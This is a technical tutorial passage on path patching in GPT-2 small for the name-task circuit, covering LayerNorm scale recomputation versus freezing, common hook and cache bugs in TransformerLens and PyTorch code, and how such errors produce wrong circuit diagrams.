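Some hypotheses require separate copies. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives the example of two heads that write to the same MLP, which two later heads then read. Suppose a researcher wants to patch the paths through the MLP from the first early head to the first later head, and from the second early head to the second later head. The MLP then has to run on different inputs for each later head. Edge patching can't do this, because it runs the MLP only once. But the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of layers.

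The IPE (Isolating Path Effects) method of Brunello and colleagues follows a single path without building all the copies. It starts with the change in the first component's output and passes only that change along the path. If x is a component's original input, f is its function and Δ is the change arriving along the path, the change it passes on is

Δ_next = f(x + Δ) − f(x)

For the path a → m → b → Y in the toy network, the sender's output changes by −2, so the MLP's output changes by 0.5(2 − 2) − 0.5(2) = −1. The original input to b is 3. Only the MLP's change is added to it, not the sender's direct effect, so b's output changes by 2(3 − 1) − 2(3) = −2. Adding this to the original output gives 7, a score of −2, as in the table.

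Testing individual paths is useful for finding out whether a head affects a later head through a particular MLP. But testing every path in GPT-2 isn't feasible, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits and extend a partial path only if its score is above a threshold. They assume that complete paths contribute no more than the partial path from which they were extended. This assumption can fail if two earlier routes have large effects with opposite signs. The partial path then has a small score, and the search discards both routes.

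On the name task in GPT-2, the search recovered 97.5% of the heads and other nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. It was therefore much better at confirming which components matter than at confirming how they connect, which was the reason for tracing paths. On a public benchmark for circuit discovery, the counterfactual version of IPE did about as well as edge patching in GPT-2, scoring 2.24 against 2.30. In the larger model Qwen-2.5 it did much worse, scoring 0.35 against 1.21, which Brunello and colleagues attribute to a search that found too few edges. The benchmark also scores edges, so they had to add up the scores of all paths that shared an edge, which discarded the differences between those paths.

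## LayerNorm: recomputing or freezing the scale

The toy network has no LayerNorm, so patching the sender changes only the terms that read from it. In GPT-2, the same patch also changes the LayerNorm scale, which changes the size of every other term in the final sum, including the outputs of heads that the student has frozen. The student can recompute the scale from the patched stream or freeze it at its value from the original run. Both choices are legitimate, but the two scores can differ a lot, sometimes in sign.

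### Why LayerNorm breaks simple addition

For a residual stream vector x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

σ = √(mean of (x_i − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries, γ and β are the learned multiplier and shift, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ cause no problem because they work on each term of a sum separately, and neither does β, which adds the same constant every time. The divisor σ, usually called the scale, causes the problem because it depends on the whole stream.

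If the final stream at END is the sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, the logit difference is

D = (u·c₁ + u·c₂ + …) / σ + constant

where u is the answer direction, the direction in the stream that raises "Mary" relative to "John", with the centring and γ already included. Replacing c₁ changes σ, which changes how much c₂ contributes even if c₂ itself stays the same.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. It leaves out the centring, because in two dimensions centring would reduce every vector to a multiple of (1, −1). It also divides by the vector's length, which differs from σ only by a constant factor. Let the stream be (6, 8) and the answer direction (1, 0). The length is 10, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6. Now patch the sender's output to zero. Hand calculation gives:

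| Sender wrote | Patched stream | New length | Score, scale recomputed | Score, scale frozen at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 8) | 8.54 | 0.351 | 0.3 |
| (−3, 0) | (9, 8) | 12.04 | 0.747 | 0.9 |
| (1, 8) | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The vector (0, 8) has no component along the answer direction, but removing the sender that wrote it raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0 if the scale is recomputed. The sender that wrote (1, 8) contributes slightly to the answer. Removing it lowers the score by 0.1 if the scale is frozen, but raises it by 0.4 if the scale is recomputed.

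### What each version measures

Recomputing the scale shows how the model's answer would change if the head had written something else. The rise to 1.0 is real in that sense, since the network would favour the answer more strongly. But a student would be wrong to conclude that the sender was writing against "Mary". The sender was only increasing the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm scaled down everything else in it.

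Freezing the scale shows how much of the original score came from what the head wrote along the answer direction. These contributions add up to the original score. Suppose the stream (6, 8) is the sum of what three senders wrote: (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 8). With the scale frozen, removing them one at a time lowers the score by 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the whole score of 0.6. With the scale recomputed, the score changes by −0.249, −0.249 and +0.4, and the sum of about −0.1 has no useful meaning.

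LayerNorm divides every contribution by the same positive number, so a change of scale can make the model's preference look stronger or weaker but can't reverse it by itself. The exception is a preference very close to zero, which the constant from β could reverse.

### What the published methods do

Wang and colleagues recompute LayerNorm everywhere, before the MLPs and receivers in pass C and before the logits in pass D. The reference code does the same.

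This also matters when the receiver is a query. If a patch makes the stream at END shorter, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the query gets longer. Apart from the query's bias, this multiplies all of the head's attention scores by the same factor, so its attention concentrates more on the tokens that already scored highest. A sender can therefore change a Name Mover's attention slightly without writing anything about the names.

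Direct logit attribution, the method from part two of the ARENA notebook, freezes the scale. In the TransformerLens demo, the function `apply_ln_to_stack` divides each component's output by the scale stored from the original run. The notebook calls this an acceptable approximation because the scale depends on the whole residual stream, while any one component usually depends on only a few directions in it. *Further comments*, a page of notes on the library's options, sensibly adds that the approximation deserves more thought when the circuit makes up a good fraction of the stream's length.

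A student can calculate both versions from the same saved stream without another forward pass:

```python
def center(v):
    return v - v.mean(-1, keepdim=True)

def scale(v):                                 # [N, T, 1]
    return (center(v).pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + 1e-5).sqrt()

orig_final = orig["blocks.11.hook_out"]       # [N, T, d_model]
patched = saved["final"]                      # from pass C

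recomputed = model.unembed(center(patched) / scale(patched))
frozen = model.unembed(center(patched) / scale(orig_final))
```

The code leaves out γ and β because the compatibility call has already folded them into the unembedding. It freezes only the final LayerNorm's scale. The scales of the LayerNorms before the MLPs still change with the patch in pass C, and a student who wants to freeze those too has to do so in that pass.

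### The link between path patching and attribution

Path patching and direct logit attribution look like different methods, but under two conditions they give the same number. Let r be the final stream in the original run and σ its scale. The attributed score of a component that writes c is

A(c) = u·c / σ

Suppose the student freezes the MLPs as well as the other heads. The patched final stream is then r + h_cf − h_orig, where h_orig and h_cf are the sender's outputs in the original and counterfactual runs. If the final scale also stays at σ, then

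direct effect = u·(r + h_cf − h_orig) / σ − u·r / σ = A(h_cf) − A(h_orig)

The direct effect exactly equals the change in the head's attributed score, so a student can test the code by checking that the two match. Both attributed scores must use the original run's scale and the original prompt's names, even though h_cf comes from another prompt.

The identity also explains why the two grids look like negatives of each other. A Name Mover's counterfactual output favours neither "Mary" nor "John", so A(h_cf) should be close to zero and the direct effect close to −A(h_orig).

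If the MLPs recompute, as they do for Wang and colleagues, each one adds its own term:

direct effect = A(h_cf − h_orig) + A(Δm_l) + … + A(Δm_11)

Here Δm_i is again the change in the output of MLP i. With the final scale frozen, a student can see how much of the score comes from the head itself and how much from each MLP.

Recomputing the final scale changes the result in a predictable way. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the formula for a single token's logit, and the same algebra works for the logit difference. If σ′ is the scale of the patched stream and the MLPs are frozen, then

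change in D = (σ/σ′ − 1) × D + (σ/σ′) × (A(h_cf) − A(h_orig))

where D leaves out the constant from β. For the sender that wrote (0, 8), the second term is zero and the first is (10/6 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.4, as in the table.

On a given prompt, the first term depends only on how much the patch changes the scale, so a head can get a non-zero score without writing anything along the answer direction. If σ/σ′ is 1.02, the logit difference rises by 2% of its original value, which is about 0.07 for the published mean of 3.56. That is far smaller than a Name Mover's effect, but it could account for a faint positive score in a part of the grid where other heads score near zero. I would compute the score with the scale frozen before giving such a head a role in the circuit.

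### Why fast edge patching still works

*How To Do Patching Fast* patches an edge by adding the change in the sender's output to the receiver's input. A reader of the post reasonably asked whether this still works with LayerNorm.

The shortcut handles the recomputed scale correctly in GPT-2 without any special treatment, because each component normalises its own copy of the stream. The stream itself remains a plain sum, so the sender's change reaches the receiver unaltered. The student adds that change to the stream, and the receiver then applies LayerNorm to the result. In the two-dimensional example, removing (3, 0) gives the receiver (3, 8), and normalising that gives 0.351.

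The post's author replied that the method would fail if LayerNorm were applied to the residual stream itself, between layers, but didn't know of any models built that way. BERT and the original 2017 transformer are, among others. In those models, each later LayerNorm rescales the sender's contribution along with everything else in the stream, so the difference changes before it reaches a distant receiver.

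### How much the scale matters in GPT-2 small

The largest published discrepancy comes from Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, they computed each head's effect on the logit of the correct next token both by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale, and by using direct logit attribution with the stored scale. In GPT-2 small, the average gap was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero because the final LayerNorm was the only nonlinear step in their calculation.

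I doubt that using attribution to check path patching would give an error anywhere near 49% on the name task. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output entirely, while path patching replaces it with the output from a very similar sentence. They also measured one token's logit rather than the difference between two names' logits. Rescaling changes either quantity in proportion to its size, and the single logit is usually much larger. On one prompt in the TransformerLens demo, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. Ignoring the bias, a ratio of 1.02 would raise the logit for "Mary" by about 0.36 but the difference by only about 0.05.

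Research on self-repair supports the same conclusion. Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for a head that an experimenter has removed or replaced, as the Backup Name Movers do. Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm causes some self-repair even when no head or MLP responds. Components' outputs tend to point in similar directions, so removing one usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They call the figure directional, which is reasonable because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100.

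The change in scale also depends on what replaces a head's output. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 99% when they used its average output, and on 91% when they used its output from unrelated text. In GPT-2 small, zeroing head 11.3 changed the scale more than the other replacements did, but for another head in layer 11 all three had similar effects. (That second head is labelled 11.11 in the text but 11.10, a Negative Name Mover, in the caption.) To keep the model closer to its normal operation, they recommend freezing LayerNorm, using path patching, or not zeroing outputs.

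In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small on the name task and measured how much this increased the effect of removing each other head. The effect of removing the Backup Name Movers grew, as expected. When they repeated the experiment with every LayerNorm scale frozen at its original value, 81% of that growth remained. Rescaling therefore explains about a fifth of the growth, and most of the backup behaviour is real.

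Freezing the scales also made the backup heads easier to find. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The average growth for all other heads went from about zero to slightly negative, so rescaling had been making unrelated heads look more important. These figures measure changes in the whole output distribution after zeroing heads, so they don't apply directly to path-patching scores.

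*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares attribution with path patching in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a range of years. The study first projected component outputs onto the logits, then repeated the analysis by path patching to the logits, which compares two sets of logits that have both passed through LayerNorm. For the neurons it examined, the results differed only in magnitude. So the choice between recomputing and freezing the scale probably won't change which heads stand out on the name task either, though there appears to be no published comparison of the two across all 144 heads.

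### Errors with the scale

Most LayerNorm bugs divide by the wrong number, or don't divide at all. Take the sender that wrote (3, 0), and suppose the whole stream in the counterfactual run is (3, 4), which has length 5. Hand calculation gives:

| Procedure | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Correct, scale recomputed | −0.249 |
| Correct, scale frozen | −0.3 |
| Subtract the raw output after normalising the stream | −3 |
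| Leave out the division altogether | −3 |
| Normalise the sender's output by itself, then subtract | −1 |
| Divide the patched stream by the counterfactual run's scale | 0 |

A student who has stored the normalised stream may mistakenly subtract a head's raw output from it to save a step. The raw output is still in the units of the unnormalised stream, so the effect comes out too large by a factor of σ, which is 10 here. On a single prompt this factor is the same for every head, so the grid has the right pattern and signs, and only the numbers on the colour bar look odd. If the student makes the same mistake at a query, the receiving head gets an input far outside its usual range and its attention can become meaningless.

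Normalising the sender's output by itself is a harder mistake to recognise. A student might write `model.ln_final(head_output)`, which computes the scale from that one head's output and ignores the rest of the residual stream. A sender that wrote (0.03, 0) would get the same score as one that wrote (3, 0), so weak heads look as important as strong ones. The formulas in Wang and colleagues' appendix place LayerNorm after the head, which could lead even a careful reader to make this mistake.

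In TransformerLens, it is easy to take the scale from the counterfactual run by mistake, because `apply_ln_to_stack` is a method of the cache and uses that cache's scale. The sender's replacement output is in the counterfactual cache, so a student calls `cf.apply_ln_to_stack(...)`. The correct call for both the original and replacement outputs is `orig.apply_ln_to_stack(...)`. In the example, the error hides the effect completely. It is probably much milder in GPT-2, because the residual stream's standard deviation varies little between forward passes, according to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024).

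The exceptions are the first token and end-of-text tokens. Baroni and colleagues note that in models with LayerNorm, the norm of the residual stream at the first position is typically close to ten times its norm elsewhere. A student who takes the scale from the start token instead of END could therefore make every attributed score several times too small.

A related mistake is to compare an unscaled dot product with a patched logit difference. Wang and colleagues plot such dot products to show that the Name Movers write in the direction of the names they attend to, and they note in a footnote that the values are "not appropriately scaled". This matters little in a plot about correlation, and they report that more complicated corrections gave similar results. But a student who compares the raw values with path-patching scores will find a large disagreement and may look for the bug in the wrong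 part of the code. The TransformerLens demo checks the scaling by applying it to the whole final residual stream and projecting the result onto the answer direction. This gives 3.552, the same as the model's average logit difference on those prompts.

Differences in scale can also distort comparisons between runs. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers, the combined attributed score of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, but each run used its own final scale. Part of that rise could come from a smaller divisor, although rescaling is very unlikely to triple a score. If the change were smaller, the student would need to use one scale for both runs before concluding that the heads wrote anything different.

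### What folding leaves behind

Loading GPT-2 with the option `fold_ln=True` leads some students to think that the library has removed LayerNorm. *Further comments* explains what actually happens. If W and b are the weights and bias of the matrix that follows a LayerNorm, the library replaces them with

W_eff = diag(γ) W

b_eff = b + βW

so γ and β no longer need steps of their own. The centring can go too, because it only deletes one direction of the stream, and the library can remove that direction from every matrix that writes to it. Division by σ can't be folded into any fixed matrix, because σ is different for every prompt and position. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) accordingly describes the component that remains as the "center and normalise" part.

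A student who misses this will multiply the saved stream by the unembedding without the division. *Further comments* gives the same error for MLPs, where `resid_mid @ W_in` should be `LayerNorm(resid_mid) @ W_in`. In path patching, this can happen when a student recomputes the MLPs by hand to save time, as in Algorithm 1. The error does more than multiply all the scores by a constant, as a missing division at the logits would, because the MLP's nonlinearity responds differently depending on the size of its input.

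The opposite mistake is to apply γ twice, which happens when a student copies the full LayerNorm formula into a notebook that uses a folded model. Because γ differs between entries of the stream, the resulting wrong weights can change the ranking of the heads as well as the size of their scores.

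## Swapped runs and faulty hooks

Path-patching code also has to take each value from the right run and insert it at the right moment. Mistakes here rarely raise an error, because activations from the two runs have the same shape.

### Two directions of patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts values from the altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt, to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts values from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one, to find which replacements restore it. Wang and colleagues use noising in their path patching.

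Most students will have practised denoising first, in the activation-patching exercises. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* also uses denoising on the name task. TransformerLens' function for patching sweeps, documented in *transformer_lens.patching*, takes `corrupted_tokens` and `clean_cache` as arguments. A student who adapts any of this code for path patching has to swap the tokens, the caches and the baseline, and can easily miss one. Some tutorials already use the other direction. For example, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* inserts corrupted values into the run on the original prompt.

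The vocabulary makes it easier to confuse the runs. *how to think about activation patching* says the terminology "can get pretty gnarly" and uses "causal tracing" for denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against that name because it also refers to a particular method that adds random noise to the embeddings. They call the run that supplies the values the source and the run that receives them the destination, but warn that these words have a different meaning in descriptions of attention.

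All this makes it plausible that most bugs are swapped variables, but one remark in the older arena-in-12-weeks guide is weak evidence for it. The newer guide omits the remark and has students state the patch direction in their report. There appears to be no public bug report of swapped runs in path patching.

The older guide recommends the variable names `clean_tokens`, `corrupted_tokens`, `clean_cache`, `corrupted_cache` and `patched_logits`. The first four show which prompt a value came from, but `patched_logits` could come from a patched run on either prompt.

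### What an exchange does to the score

The toy network has a = 2 in the original run and a = 0 in the counterfactual run. If the student fully swaps the two runs, the baseline is 0 instead of 9. The sender is set to 2, the MLP's recomputed value is 1, and the later head stays frozen at 0, so Y is 3 and the score is +3 instead of −3.

A student who adapts old code may also exchange only some of the variables. Hand calculation gives:

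| Exchanged | a | m | b | Y | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct) | 2 → 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Both caches and the baseline | 0 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Both caches, but not the baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Only the cache that supplies the sender | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the cache that supplies the frozen heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

In GPT-2, these mistakes produce very different grids in the sweep to the final residual stream. After a complete exchange, the same five heads stand out as in the correct grid, but with their signs reversed. If the student exchanges the caches but keeps the old baseline, every score shifts down by roughly 3.56, so the whole grid is strongly negative and the Name Movers are the least negative cells. If the student takes the sender from the wrong cache, every score is zero.

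If a student takes the frozen heads' outputs from the counterfactual cache by mistake, all 144 scores are identical. Every head then has its counterfactual output, and the word at END is "to" in both prompts, so the final residual stream at END is identical to the one in the counterfactual run, whichever head the student is testing.

Running pass C on the wrong tokens doesn't affect the result in this exercise if both caches are correct, because the hooks overwrite every head and the embedding at END is the same in both prompts. The mistake does matter when the receiver is at S2, where the two prompts have different names. Using the wrong tokens in pass D matters whenever the student runs a real forward pass.

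### Signs and percentages

Completely swapping the runs is the easiest of these errors to explain away. The student expects the Name Movers to have negative scores and finds positive ones, but the previous exercise also gave them positive scores. Plotting libraries offer each colour scale in both orders, so the student can attribute the difference to the scale. Reversing it, or multiplying the scores by −1, makes the grid look like the published one.

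The reversed grid isn't an exact copy, because LayerNorm and the MLPs are nonlinear. More importantly, the repair fails at the next step. Suppose the receivers are now the Name Movers' queries and the runs are still swapped. Pass D runs on the prompt with Anna, Peter and Tom. The S-Inhibition Heads' original outputs can change where the Name Movers attend, but the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy, so the logit difference between those names should hardly move. The student gets an almost blank grid and may conclude that nothing controls the Name Movers' attention.

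Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the general problem. Suppose a component C works only if A and B are both correct. Breaking either one breaks C, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't fix C, so denoising finds neither. The Name Movers are an example, since they need both the right query and the right name to copy. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. The two directions can therefore disagree even when the code is correct, and changing the sign of one experiment's result doesn't give the result of the other.

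Swapping the runs also distorts percentages. Wang and colleagues divide each change by the original run's logit difference. A student who has swapped the runs and divides by "the baseline" uses the counterfactual run's logit difference instead. That difference is 0 in the toy network, and in GPT-2 with three-name prompts it should average close to zero but not exactly zero. If it is 0.05 and a patch raises the score by 1, the reported effect is 2,000%, while the correct denominator of 3.56 gives 28%. If it is −0.05, the reported effect is −2,000%, which has the expected sign even though the calculation is wrong.

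Dividing each prompt's change in score by its own baseline and then averaging is worse. If two prompts have baselines of 0.1 and −0.1, and a head raises the score by 1 on both, the percentages are 1,000% and −1,000%, which average to zero.

The arena-in-12-weeks guide uses a different formula for denoising:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

It warns that a small denominator makes this ratio unstable too. The denominator is the gap between the two runs, which is 9 in the toy network, so the formula doesn't fail just because one run scores zero. The formula measures the part of the score that remains, which is (6 − 0)/9 = 67% for the correct patch, whereas the convention of Wang and colleagues measures the part that the patch removed, which is −33%.

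The choice of altered prompt can also hide the exchange. If the student changes only the second "John" to "Mary", as the guide does, the altered prompt has its own right answer. In the toy network this corresponds to a = −2, which makes m = −1, b = −6 and Y = −9. By hand calculation, the correct patch gives a score of −6, or −6/9 = −67%. A complete exchange gives a score of +6, but the baseline is then −9, so the percentage is again −67%. The student has run the same experiment on the partner prompts, and the negative baseline cancels the score's change of sign.

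Patching into such a prompt can also make a head appear to restore the right name when it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model weakens that preference and raises the logit difference.

### A freezing hook that undoes the patch

A student may write one hook that patches the sender and another that freezes all the heads in a layer:

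```python
hooks = [(z_name(layer), patch_sender)]
hooks += [(z_name(i), freeze) for i in range(12)]   # also hits the sender's layer
```

Both hooks run at the sender's layer in the order they were registered, so `freeze` runs second and restores the sender's original output. Pass C then repeats pass B, and all 144 scores are zero apart from rounding error. If the plotting code chooses the colour range automatically, that rounding error may look like a pattern.

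Both TransformerLens and PyTorch have a `prepend=True` option that makes a new hook run before the existing ones. When two hooks replace the same values, the one that runs last determines the result, so a student who prepends the sender's patch, thinking this gives it priority, will get the same zeros. The reference code avoids the problem by using one hook per layer to both freeze and patch.

In a PyTorch forum thread, *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user zeroed attention heads with one set of hooks and read the attention weights with another. The weights didn't change, so the user suspected the hooks were running in the wrong order and tried `prepend=True`. This apparently fixed the order, but the weights still didn't change. An attention layer computes its weights before its output, and according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward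 hook runs after the module has computed its output. Editing that output therefore can't change the weights that produced it, whatever order the hooks run in.

If a hook builds a new tensor instead of editing the one it received, forgetting to return the new tensor also gives a grid of zeros, because neither the freezing nor the patch takes effect.

### Editing the cache in place

The reference code copies the stored activations with `.clone()` before changing them. Without the copy, the sender's patch changes the cache itself:

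```python
new_z = orig[z_name(i)]                          # .clone() is missing
if i == layer:
    new_z[:, :, head] = cf[z_name(i)][:, :, head]   # writes into orig
```

The first sender's score is correct. For the second sender, the "original" cache still contains the first sender's counterfactual output, so pass C patches both heads. By the end of the sweep, it patches all 144 heads.

Using a and then b as senders to the output shows this in the toy network. Hand calculation gives:

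| Sender | Correct score | First sweep with the faulty code | Second sweep with the same cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3 | −3 | −9 |
| b | −6 | −9 | −9 |

Each cell shows the joint effect of every head up to that point, reading the grid left to right and top to bottom. The early rows will probably be faint. The scores should fall sharply at 9.6, fall again at 9.9 and 10.0, and stay low until the Negative Name Mover 10.7 raises them. Heads 10.1 to 10.6 therefore look as important as the Name Movers. Some of them are on the published list of Backup Name Movers, which makes the picture more convincing.

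The score in the last cell, for head 11.11, should be near −3.56, because by then every head has its counterfactual output and the logits at END are those of the counterfactual run. If the student runs the sweep again without repeating pass B, all 144 cells have that value.

This error can also come from combining two correct examples. The TransformerLens documentation on hooks shows a patching hook that returns a stored activation directly and another hook that sets one head to zero by editing the activation it receives. Each works by itself, but if the second runs after the first at the same point, it can write its zeros into the cache. A student who fixes the order of `patch_sender` and `freeze` from the previous example can run into the same problem. A notebook in the documentation of Tuned Lens, another interpretability library, uses a safer pattern, roughly `result[:] = cache[hook.name]`,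 which copies the stored values into the live activation and leaves the cache unchanged.

### Hooks left on the model

Hooks that a student attaches with `add_hook` stay on the model after the forward pass. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls this the main "footgun" of PyTorch hooks and gives the typical case of someone adding a fixed hook while the broken one is still attached. The fixed hook overwrites the broken one's edit if it replaces the whole activation, but both take effect if it edits only one head.

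In the exercise with the Name Movers' queries, the leftover hooks may be the ones from pass C:

```python
for i in range(12):
    model.add_hook(z_name(i), freeze(i))         # pass C, never removed
model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=save_hooks + insert_hooks)
```

This example also merges two passes, but even with separate runs, pass D would still have every head's output fixed. The inserted queries would have no effect on the answer, and the logits would show only the sender's direct effect on the output. The toy score would be −3 instead of −6, and the GPT-2 grid would be the one from the first exercise, as if the student had skipped pass D.

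A hook left over from an earlier exercise can cause an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the student knocked out head 9.9 by setting its output to zero and forgot to remove the hook. The hook runs before the ones that store activations in passes A and B, so both caches contain zeros for 9.9, and its cell in the new grid is exactly zero. The other heads' scores now come from a model without 9.9, in which the backup heads may already have partly replaced it. The grid still shows 9.6 and 10.0, so it looks like a slightly imperfect replication.

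The current TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about when the library removes hooks. According to the reference page, `run_with_hooks` removes all hooks at the end by default, while the `hooks` context manager removes only those it added. According to the separate page on hooks, manually added ones don't disappear automatically. The safe course is to use `run_with_hooks` throughout and call `model.reset_hooks()` before pass A. By default, that call leaves hooks registered as permanent in place.

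In plain PyTorch, registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` removes the hook. If a student stores the handles in a list and then reruns the notebook cell that creates the list, the student loses the handles, but the hooks remain on the model.

### A loop variable read too late

A Python function looks up an outside variable when it runs, not when the programmer defines it. This causes trouble if a student builds all the patches first and uses them later:

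```python
patches = {}
for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):
        def patch(z, hook):
            z[:, :, head] = cf[hook.name][:, :, head]   # reads head when it runs
            return z
        patches[layer, head] = patch
```

After the loop, `head` is 11. If the code that runs the patches doesn't give `head` a new value, every patch replaces head 11 of its layer. With correct freezing, all 12 cells in row 9 then contain the score for head 9.11, all 12 in row 10 contain the score for head 10.11, and so on, so the grid shows horizontal stripes. None of the five heads with strong direct effects is number 11 in its layer, so these scores are probably small, but an automatic colour range can make the stripes look dramatic.

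The error is confusing because it is intermittent. A patch works if the student creates and runs it in the same step of the loop, because `head` still has the right value. In a notebook, it also works if a later loop happens to reuse the name `head`. Moving the code into a function or renaming a variable can then break a previously correct result.

Freezing hooks are more exposed, because the student has to build all 12 before running any of them. In `[(z_name(i), lambda z, hook: orig[z_name(i)]) for i in range(12)]`, each hook is attached to the right layer but returns layer 11's stored activations. The shapes match, so nothing crashes. The forward pass is nonsense for every sender, and the grid will probably show a large, nearly identical shift in all 144 cells.

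The solution is to bind the value when creating the hook. The reference code does this with `make_hook(i)`, and the user in *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?* wrote a function that creates a separate hook for each head. A default argument also works, as in `def patch(z, hook, head=head)`.

### A whole layer instead of one head

Stripes also appear when the student forgets to select the head:

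```python
if i == layer:
    new_z = cf[z_name(i)].clone()     # replaces all 12 heads
```

Each cell now shows the joint direct effect of its whole layer. Row 9 should be strongly negative throughout, because it contains two Name Movers. In row 10, the effects of 10.0 and 10.7 partly cancel, and row 11 is likely to be positive because of 11.10. With the previous error, by contrast, row 9 shows only the score of head 9.11. A student who averages each row to summarise the layers won't notice anything wrong.

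Patching an activation that no longer has separate heads is a harder mistake to recognise. The code in the forum thread *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?* takes the output vector of a whole attention module, cuts it into 32 equal pieces and zeroes one piece as if it belonged to one head. But in the kind of model the code appears to use, the module has already applied the output matrix and added the heads together, so each piece contains a few coordinates of the sum of all 32 heads. Nobody in the thread mentions this, and the original question about hook order doesn't depend on it.

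The equivalent mistake in GPT-2 small is to reshape `hook_attn_out`, the summed output of a layer's heads, into 12 pieces of 64 numbers. The code for "head 6" then replaces entries 384 to 447 of the layer's total output. With the MLPs and the LayerNorm scale frozen, the 12 scores in a row still add up to the layer's effect, but the individual scores don't correspond to heads. There are no stripes to reveal the error. The last three rows show scattered positive and negative cells, much like a real result, and the student may then study the attention pattern of whichever "head" has the largest score.

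## How a wrong score becomes a wrong circuit diagram

In the backward trace, each sweep takes its receivers from the previous sweep's results, so an early wrong score affects every later sweep. A missing freeze, for example, makes heads that act through other heads look as if they write directly to the output. Nobody appears to have published a trace run with this bug, so the account below is inferred from how the algorithm works.

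### One error through the whole trace

If the student forgets to freeze the later heads in the first sweep, the three Name Movers probably still stand out, but so do the S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, because patching them changes where the Name Movers attend. The student then draws arrows from all seven heads to the output and labels each head as writing the answer. Early heads such as 3.0 may also appear in the grid if the code patches each sender at every position, which is harmless only when the other heads are frozen.

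The label determines what the student tests next. Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, so the natural receiver is their queries at END. A student who thinks 8.6 is a Name Mover will patch its queries too. Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect through the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, so the student will see almost no effect, even if they have fixed the freeze by then. The main input to 8.6 arrives through its values at S2, which a student looking for Name Movers has no reason to test, so the student may conclude that no earlier head controls 8.6.

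If the student saves the queries of all seven heads and inserts them together, the S-Inhibition Heads appear again, now as senders. This is correct, because they do feed the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. But the diagram now shows a group of heads feeding itself, and the student has to invent an explanation, perhaps that early name-writing heads help later ones.

A student who does go on to the values at S2 will find heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, as in the published trace. The student will draw these arrows correctly but misread them. The four heads mainly supply the position of the first "John", which the S-Inhibition Heads use to steer the Name Movers away from it. In the student's diagram, the four heads feed heads that supposedly write "Mary", so they seem to carry information about the answer.

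A chain of three heads shows how many arrows the error can add. Let d be 2 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run, with s = d, n = s and Y = n. The three heads stand for a Duplicate Token Head, an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover. Hand calculation gives these scores:

| Sender and receiver | Correct | No freeze in the first sweep | No freeze in any sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| n → Y | −2 | −2 | −2 |
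| s → Y | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| d → Y | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| s → n | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| d → n | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| d → s | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Arrows drawn | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The false arrows have the same score as the true ones, so no threshold can separate them. A student who writes one patching function and uses it throughout is more likely to get the result in the last column. A chain of k heads has k true arrows, but without freezing the student draws k(k + 1)/2. For the four stages from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers, that is ten arrows instead of four.

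### Why the diagram still looks right

All three diagrams contain the same three heads, and every head in the student's diagram of GPT-2 may likewise belong to the published circuit. Only a few cells stood out in each grid, and the diagram gives a plausible account of how the model gets from the repeated name to the answer. A student who checks the list of heads against the paper will find that it matches, but the mistake is in the arrow from 8.6 to the output or in the label on 8.6.

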